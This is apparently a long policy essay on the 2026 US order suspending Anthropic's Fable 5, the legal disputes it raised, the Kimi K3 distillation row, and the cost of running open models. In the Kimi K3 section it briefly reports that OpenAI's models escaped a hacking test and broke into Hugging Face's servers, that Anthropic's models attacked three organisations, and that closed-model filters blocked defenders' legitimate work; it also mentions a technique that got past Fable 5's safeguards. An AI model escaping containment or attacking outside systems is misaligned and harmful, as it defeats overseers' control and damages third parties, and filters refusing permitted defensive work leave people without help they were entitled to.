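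In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new frontier models.

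Anthropic and the government then negotiated in private for two and a half weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

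The return came with conditions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic says it will also give officials earlier access to important models and set aside staff and computing power for government testing.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on X. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

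### Whether a conversation with a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

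The letter cited two legal grounds, and both fit the order poorly. The first is a regulation on military and intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard Law Review notes that the order also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second is a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the law's consultation and public-notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

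Even if the government may control the models, it still has to show that using one counts as exporting it. Its argument would have to go roughly like this:

1. Export law covers technology as well as physical goods.
2. Someone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in law exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
3. Anthropic releases its model to each person who uses it.
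4. So Anthropic needs a licence before a foreigner may use the model, even in Ohio.

The third step is the doubtful one, because a person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. The House passed its remote access bill because existing law did not seem to cover such use.

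The government could reply that a conversation is more like a release if the user is distilling the model, as Anthropic has often accused foreign companies of doing. The Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the object code of ordinary software, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore be an export, regardless of where the model's weights were located. This could justify a ban on certain answers, but the letter restricted the whole model, including its help with harmless tasks such as recipes and tax returns. To defend that broader restriction, the government would have to show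 that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

The order is easier to defend for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, since weights are plainly technology. But enforcing it against them could have been counterproductive, because some might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The order did not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore overstate the effect in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* when they claim that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born.

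According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exception for widely distributed software, because so many people were using the models. The exception fits an open-weight model far better, since Anthropic offered the public a service and never released the software itself. A company that had published its weights would therefore have had a better defence in court than Anthropic did, and its model would have been harder to withdraw.

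### Whether the order was a prior restraint

Some critics called the order "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". Although it came three days after the release, it blocked every answer the models would have given afterwards. The critics' first difficulty is establishing whose expression it restrained. A court might not accept that a model's answers are Anthropic's speech. Users have a better claim, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, and many of those who lost access were Americans.

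If a court treated the order as a licensing scheme for speech, the government would probably lose. The letter to Anthropic included none of the safeguards that Mark and Scher think an AI licence would need. The absence of those safeguards also helped Daniel Bernstein win his case over encryption software. The government's best defence would be to cite the DVD case, in which judges upheld a ban on a program because of what it did. That defence would require evidence of what Fable 5 could do, and the government has not published any.

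Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. No court appears to have ruled on the case, and a judge may well find it moot, so the next company to get such a letter will know little more about its legality than Anthropic did.

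### A real danger or a grudge

David Sacks defended the shutdown. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail badly enough to allow the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said Anthropic had then put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix or withdraw it. Two months later, he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI". These positions are hard to reconcile, because a sudden order from a cabinet secretary seems at least as centralised a form of control as a public testing agency.

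Others took the danger seriously without endorsing the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that a model like Mythos could give an attacker real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its protections failed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Anthropic's main reply was that Fable 5 added little marginal risk. It tested older and weaker models on the same material, and several, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do so too, even its small Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

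Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named models that the government could test for itself. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but it shows only that this failure added little danger. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 without safeguards as better at attacking software than any other model, so officials were right to care whether the safeguards worked.

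EFF thought the export order might be a further punishment of Anthropic, because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary review. By its account, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A court temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the same suspicion. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, weakened the government's case by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

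The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against pure retaliation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. The evidence is not strong, because OpenAI received only a request while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution, although officials say they asked Anthropic first. Both explanations fit the known facts, and both may be partly true. A published finding would have let outsiders judge between them.

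### Worse than an "FDA for AI"

Earlier in 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. Libertarians objected, and the administration backed away from the idea. After 12 June, several of those libertarians decided that the proposal they had opposed was less bad than the order.

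Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the order in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. He argued that a medicines regulator is slow and bureaucratic, but companies know they must deal with it. He compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why. He expected companies to hold back new models if a similar order could shut down any of them, since all software has flaws that someone will eventually find.

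Londoño (2026), of the Cato Institute, called the result a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. He argued that the review is voluntary only on paper, because a company that declines to cooperate can expect the government to use some legal tool against it, such as an export control or a supply-chain label. In a formal system, the regulator would at least have to give technical reasons, and the company could appeal. Under the present one, nobody outside the talks knows why Fable 5 was considered too dangerous on 12 June but safe enough on 30 June.

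OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 suggests that other developers had drawn the lesson Londoño describes, so Anthropic's punishment may not have been an isolated quarrel. When Trump signed the June order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would amount to involuntary licensing, and claimed vindication on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. The clause disclaiming any licence did not prevent this, because it limits only what agencies may do under that section of the order, and Commerce relied on export law instead.

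The economist Tyler Cowen worried more about the precedent than the procedure. He wrote in The Free Press that the government had crossed a new line by declaring a model too dangerous for unrestricted use, and that this could "cripple AI progress" around the world. Cowen disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. His fear looks exaggerated so far. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, GPT-5.6 launched broadly 12 days after its limited release, and both companies have since released stronger models.

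Many of Anthropic's critics enjoyed the order. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had written that governments should be able to block a frontier model if outside testers found its risks unacceptable, and people on social media told the company that it had got what it asked for. Chilson did not join in, but he thought the order might still help Anthropic, because the government had now blocked a model once and the company could offer its preferred licensing scheme as the reasonable alternative.

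The charge of hypocrisy is unfair. Amodei had asked in his essay for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. But the critics are right that a company that spends years telling officials its technology is dangerous cannot control what they do once they believe it. Officials may act without waiting for Congress to design the careful process the company wanted.

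### One company, one switch

Less than five hours passed between the letter's arrival and Willison's failed greeting. Advocates of open weights had predicted such a shutdown. Hundreds of millions of people, in countries with their own laws and courts, lost access to Fable 5 because one American official wrote to one company, and they had no say in the decision.

The same letter could not have recalled published weights, and foreign companies saw the opportunity. A day after the shutdown, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which it promoted as a model that no border could cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the order. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and advertising of the release. The order probably had a more lasting effect on foreign governments and companies, which now have a concrete reason to avoid relying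 on an American service.

Central control over the model also provided the benefit that safety-first advocates want from it. Once Anthropic had built its new filter, every Fable 5 user got it at the same time, whether they wanted it or not, which would have been impossible with published weights. If the Amazon researchers had found something truly dangerous, responding in five hours would have been impressive.

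However, shutting down a model is effective only to the extent that the alternatives are weaker. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the ability that alarmed the government could have got it during those 19 days by downloading Kimi K2.7. The order took a tool away from people who defend networks and barely inconvenienced attackers. Such an order would make more sense for a model much more capable than any that people can download, and Mythos 5 without its safeguards may have been one.

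### The secret framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework for selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Sacks had warned that a testing agency would give large firms this sort of advantage, which in this case arose without one.

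In October Adam Conner, who had argued at the Center for American Progress against de facto licensing, published *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still could not find out which models the framework covers or who has access to it. It was also unclear whether a company in the programme may share its models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain, for example, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

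The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The records include the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

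Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would learn what the agency worries about. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the government could still say which kinds of ability bring a model under review and how much evidence it needs.

Conner's earlier article warns, for example, that officials could decide before an election that the Republican National Committee was a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee was not, without anyone else knowing. There is no sign that this has happened. Independent testers would offer some protection, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

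Open-weight models may be outside the framework altogether. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column in the Japanese trade press, says they are and calls the distinction strange. Nobody can confirm this because the framework's text is secret. If the column is right, the government reviews models that it could later withdraw but not open-weight models, which it could not withdraw.

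### What the critics asked Congress to do

Chilson and Londoño both responded to the shutdown by asking Congress to pass a law on frontier models, rather than demanding that the government leave AI alone. Chilson wants clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Londoño wants rules that apply only to significant risks, with limits on regulators' power. After getting its models back, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that treats all frontier developers equally. Rozenshtein and Conner also want Congress to act.

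These people now agree on much of the procedure. All of them prefer published rules to private letters, and few safety advocates would defend the way the Commerce Department acted in June. The Atlantic Council proposes a fairly detailed set of rules. The department's testing centre would evaluate models instead of the NSA, and the department could restrict a model only after the centre had made a written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

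The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were back after 19 days. The written finding might have helped, because Anthropic could have contested it with the tests it ran on other models. The finding could also have made a company more willing to cooperate, although the Atlantic Council warns that developers will tell testers less if what they say can trigger a shutdown.

There is less agreement on what the law should allow. Londoño still considers approval before release a deeply flawed way to govern AI, and Chilson expects Anthropic to use the episode to argue for it. Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a model before anyone uses it. The Atlantic Council would require evidence of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a model already in use. That standard should satisfy most libertarians, but like the strictest reading of Montana's test, it would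 make officials wait for the harm to happen. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that take different sides on this question, which a later section compares.

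## Kimi K3 and the dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Five weeks after the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model nearly as capable and promised to publish its weights. American officials could not stop the release with a letter, so they considered stopping Americans from using the model instead.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Until then, people could use it only through Moonshot's service. The company admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 beat most other models on public tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by Nathan Lambert, put the best open model three to five months behind the best closed ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought six months more likely, partly because Moonshot had run every test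 at the model's most expensive setting.

K3 cost about half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. Moonshot had not submitted it for the White House's voluntary review and said almost nothing about risks in its announcement. In the same week, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Lambert explained this by saying that the Chinese government watches for dangers and had not found serious ones in current models. Dean Ball of OpenAI attributed it mostly to "strategic blindness" in a post reproduced by onusoz (2026).

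On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose models were responsible, reported that staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. Those models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

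The next day the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, and officials began discussing sanctions. More than 150 companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's view the same day.

### What distillation is and whether Moonshot did it

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. This takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it doesn't require the stronger model's weights. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

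American complaints about distillation date to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the complaint in April and predicted that models built through distillation might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting it.

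In July, as Stan reported, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that publishing a model openly did not excuse stealing American technology, and raised the possibility of sanctions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied the charge, and quotes Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have contributed much to K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3.

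But K3 has some of Claude's habits, and one user found that it claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. It could have picked up these habits from older Claude models, or from Claude's answers posted online. Thezvi concluded that distillation clearly explained part of K3's quality, but nowhere near all of it. Lambert thought it contributed little. Ball, who works for one of the companies that complain about distillation, also thought it could not explain K3's performance.

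The allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 has little to do with open weights, since Moonshot could have done the same and kept K3 closed. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics calls the alleged conduct a failure of API security. He thinks the laboratories should prevent it themselves, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. A believer in property rights can object to the fraudulent accounts and the broken contracts, but it is hard to call the conduct "theft" when Anthropic still has its model. Axios notes that critics also consider Anthropic poorly placed to make the accusation, because it settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

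Safety-first advocates worry that distillation can carry abilities from a guarded model into one that anybody can modify. The guarded model's refusals may limit this. One security tester found K3 surprisingly weak at finding software flaws for a model so good at programming. This may be because Fable 5 refuses many questions about finding such flaws, which would have left K3 few answers to learn from, but nobody has confirmed it.

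### The industry letter, claim by claim

The letter Microsoft published was meant to head off restrictions on Chinese models, but it never mentions China or Kimi K3. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights lower prices by creating competition among model developers and among cloud, chip and application companies. This is probably their strongest claim, because several companies can host the same open model and have to compete on price and service. But open models put only limited pressure on closed ones, because much of the price of an answer covers computing, whoever made the model. For many tasks, Thezvi would pay ten times as much for a better model. A start-up that builds on K3 also still depends on Moonshot or another developer to publish the next model.

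**Customer control.** Companies want to keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. That dependence had just left Fable 5's customers without their model for 19 days. A bank that runs K3 on its own machines can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Commerce Department decides. But few organisations own the hardware for a model of that size. Those that rent it depend on a cloud company, though they can move the model to another one.

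**Defence.** The letter says defenders need models about as capable as those that attackers use. The Hugging Face incident is a good example, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the signatories draw. The attacking models were OpenAI's own, and a company can change the filters that hindered the defenders. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. Hugging Face says the episode is no argument against safety measures on closed models. It advises having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an attack, which seems sensible for anyone who can afford it. It is much less certain whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers overall, as the evidence on gpt-oss and pandemics showed.

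**Single points of failure.** The signatories write that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them makes each failure worse. Events in July supported this argument too. OpenAI had failed to contain its models, and Anthropic then reported that its own had attacked three organisations. But the signatories combine two dangers that call for different remedies. Having many suppliers helps when a service goes down, because customers who have another model can carry on. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, releasing more copies increases the number of people who could misuse it.

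The letter also defends distillation as a common and useful technique, while acknowledging that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. It calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address such extraction, and Amodei agrees.

Other signatories besides Nvidia also stood to gain from open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, gives the example of Replit, which sells AI tools for making software and would benefit from cheaper models because it does not make its own. OpenAI's interest is less obvious because K3 competes with its products. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government deciding which models companies may offer. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to sign, since it sells access to closed models at premium prices.

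### Amodei's alternative to a ban

In Anthropic's reply, Amodei agreed with the letter about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would address neither of his two main fears.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's. That could happen whether or not the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that someone will use a capable model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. But such attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so banning those businesses from using K3 would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

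Instead, he wanted chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to his testing proposal. If American officials had tested K3 and found it too dangerous, Moonshot could still have published it, and the United States could then only have told Americans not to use it, which Amodei considers useless. He recognises this, and says testing would have to be global and include China. He hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too. Without such an agreement, the tests would restrain American developers,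 but a determined attacker could still use a Chinese model.

Just Security suspects that Anthropic wants to ban Chinese models based on unproven distillation claims while sparing American open models. Amodei does not propose this in the statement, and he opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese models. But he does not define the "policy interventions" against distillation. The sanctions Bessent had threatened against Moonshot could come close to a ban in practice if they made American cloud companies afraid to host K3.

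### Whether free models slow progress

Ball's post of 17 July called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". His reasoning, filled out a little, goes like this:

1. A frontier laboratory pays for its next model with revenue from the current one and with money from investors who expect future profits.
2. A free model that is nearly as good limits what the laboratory can charge.
3. Lower expected profits discourage investment in data centres.
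4. So the most capable models improve more slowly.

If nobody can make money by building models, he also expects the state to end up providing them as "digital public infrastructure", which he calls "full AI communism". As evidence, he says that when he worked in the White House, supposed accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models cheaply and then give them away. The July letter makes a milder request of the same kind, asking policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools.

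Stout answered that competition normally turns products into commodities, whose rival versions are close substitutes, and that this is now happening to models. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it, and the profits moved to other products. He also thinks Ball contradicts himself: if customers still pay extra for frontier models, the free ones are little threat, and if they stop, the extra quality was not worth the price.

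That last argument is incomplete, because even if customers refuse to pay for the best model when a similar one will be free in six months, somebody still has to pay for the research that both depend on. This is the usual problem with inventions that rivals can copy, and it is one reason governments grant patents. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because thousands of programmers could each contribute a small part, whereas one organisation has to find hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Stout's argument about communism is stronger. A company such as Nvidia can afford to give models away because they help it sell something else, so private money need not disappear.

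Lambert accepts that open models reduce the laboratories' profits and slow progress at the frontier, but he welcomes this because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and because cheap models help ordinary businesses adopt AI. Openness also speeds progress, since published research helps everyone build better models. K3's design drew on a technique that first appeared in late 2024 and that academics had done much to develop, and Alibaba's recent models use a related one. onusoz made the point sarcastically, telling Ball that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science. But a company can publish its methods without publishing its weights, so this supports open research more than it supports open-weight models.

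The argument divides accelerationists and libertarians. If Ball is right, someone who wants the most powerful AI as soon as possible should want Anthropic and OpenAI to earn large profits, and might even be glad to see free competitors held back. A libertarian has no reason to care, because libertarians think people should be free to publish and download models whether or not this speeds up AI progress. They also disagree about the publicly funded data centre, which an accelerationist could support as a way to train more models and a libertarian would oppose as a subsidy.

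Ball suspects that many accelerationists like open weights mainly because nobody can govern them, which is really a libertarian motive. That may be true of some, but others want to accelerate something different. Ball measures progress by the best model in existence, while a start-up founder may care more about how quickly good models become cheap, and open weights help with that.

### What a ban could do

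Officials had considered restricting Chinese models in 2025, and K3 revived the idea. Axios, as quoted by Interconnects, reported that the earlier options included adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Another option was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. In July officials also floated an emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

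The legal tools are poorly suited to restricting a downloadable file. A source told Axios that putting Moonshot on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access, but Stout argues that the list restricts what Americans send to the company, not what they download from it, and that freely published software generally falls outside the export rules.

IEEPA exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. The government could argue that weights are not informational because people cannot read them. A challenger could reply that the exemption expressly covers compact discs, which also require a machine to read.

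Officials would have a better chance with a rule aimed at services. Stout mentions the order against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, as a template. Because K3 needs data-centre hardware, a rule that stopped American cloud companies from running it would put it out of reach of most American start-ups. One founder told CEPA that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". He had an interest in saying so, and many of them could presumably switch to a more expensive model.

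Such a rule could not remove the copies. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on one ordinary hard drive. After 27 July anyone in the world could keep a copy, and a foreign cloud company could run the model beyond the reach of American law. A company could also modify K3 and rename it, which would make it hard to trace.

Someone planning to attack a hospital's network would not obey the ban. Lambert worries that the ban would leave Americans with closed models that refuse security work, while attackers abroad use Chinese models to look for weaknesses. Hugging Face would have been worse off in July if a ban had kept it from using GLM-5.2.

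A ban would therefore mainly affect law-abiding companies. That could be useful if the danger were a hidden flaw in a Chinese model that runs a power station, or a bank's dependence on a supplier that Beijing controls. But those are reasons for a much narrower rule that keeps particular models out of critical infrastructure. Preventing misuse by criminals would have required stopping the release before 27 July, which only the Chinese government could have done.

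Ball expected a less formal approach, guessing that the administration would see that its best strategy was to have agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese models, which "needn't be that well justified", until regulated companies stopped using them. CEPA describes this as Ball's advice, while thezvi insists it was a prediction, and the wording allows either reading. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Stout objects that vague warnings would protect American companies without anyone having to prove harm. In one respect they would be worse than a ban, because a company could do little to contest them, whereas it could challenge a ban in court.

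### Testing every model

Just Security argues for treating Chinese and American models alike. Its proposal would let any capable model onto the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Officials or an industry body would keep testing afterwards and could withdraw a model if they found a new problem. Claims of intellectual property theft would go to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the country after hearing evidence.

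The proposal has several advantages over a ban. It would allow a harmless Chinese model and stop a dangerous American one, so officials could not easily use safety as an excuse to protect domestic companies. China could hardly call the proposal unfair, since it already requires developers to get models approved before offering them to the public, though it checks mainly for forbidden content. The proposal is also practical, at least on a small scale, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already made a preliminary assessment of K3.

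But a government can withdraw market access from a hosting company, not from a person who already has the file. If K3 passed in August and a tester found a serious danger in October, cloud companies could stop offering it, but existing copies would keep working. Testing before release would help much more, but it requires the developer's own government to take part. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency for this reason.

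Libertarians would also dispute its claim that industry and government agree on testing. The July letter calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms, and many people who would welcome published test results would object to a law that forbids releasing a model without them. A rule that only required developers to test models and publish the results would satisfy more of them, and customers could still use the results to avoid a dangerous model.

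### What the government had done by December

By early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have banned Americans from downloading or using Chinese open-weight models. According to Ball, however, several federal departments and Congress had blocked their own employees from using Chinese AI. A senior Pentagon official replied that the law Congress passed in 2026 covered only DeepSeek's models and allowed waivers.

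CEPA judged that the opponents of a ban seemed to be winning by August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage American laboratories to publish more open models. CEPA also supports the report that the government's secret review framework leaves out open-weight models.

The strongest official statement was a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said distillation was the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3. They called distillation itself a legitimate technique, and said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the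 allegations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download. These oddities are a reason not to treat every item in the advisory as established, though they don't refute its main accusation.

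The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. That gives honest researchers one more reason to prefer a downloaded model, which nobody can secretly change.

The companies' own defences against distillation may have had more effect than the threats of sanctions. One of The Business Times' sources said they had already helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as facing pressure on both chips and distillation. The next models from Z.AI and Moonshot will test Kratsios's prediction that distilled abilities would not last. If they stay within a few months of the frontier, Lambert was probably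 right that distillation mattered little. If they fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was less distillation or fewer chips.

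## Who can run and train open models

Since July, anyone with a large hard drive has been able to keep a copy of Kimi K3. But a copy disperses power only if its owner can run it, and independence from the large companies will last only if someone outside them can also train the model's successors.

### The memory K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and a program that runs it has to keep them all in fast memory next to the chips. At four bits (half a byte) each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require at least 18 H100s. The user's text and the model's intermediate results take up additional memory.

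K3 does less computation per token than its size suggests. It divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so it computes each token with about 104 billion weights. But the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

Four bits per weight is the right figure for this estimate. According to Moonshot's model card, the company trained K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward to work with four-bit weights, so running it that way loses no quality. The actual files are slightly bigger than 1.4 terabytes because each block of 32 weights also needs a shared scaling number and Moonshot left some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision (SemiAnalysis' InferenceX page). The full 1.56 terabytes would take 20 H100s.

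In practice, even 20 chips would not work. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a cloud company, says the software splits each layer equally among the chips, and K3's dimensions allow at most 32 equal parts. The next size down is 16, which is too few with 80-gigabyte chips, so Hyperstack used 32. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, says K3 barely fits on one machine with eight B300s, which are newer chips with more memory. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

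### What it costs

The table shows what these set-ups cost. An H100 lists at $36,500 and a B200 costs about 400,000 yuan in China, according to 字母榜, a Chinese technology outlet. 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) puts the price of 64 chips at about 17 million yuan, a third less than they would cost at 字母榜's prices. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rates for newer chips come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

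| Set-up | Buying the chips alone | Renting, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on 18 H100s (theoretical minimum) | $660,000 | $49 |
| K3 on 32 H100s | $1.2 million | $88, or $64 for capacity the owner can reclaim |
| K3 on 8 B300s | over $450,000 | $87 |
| K3 on 64 B200s (Moonshot's advice) | $2.4–3.7 million | $609 |
| gpt-oss-20b on a laptop | roughly $1,000 for the whole computer | nothing |

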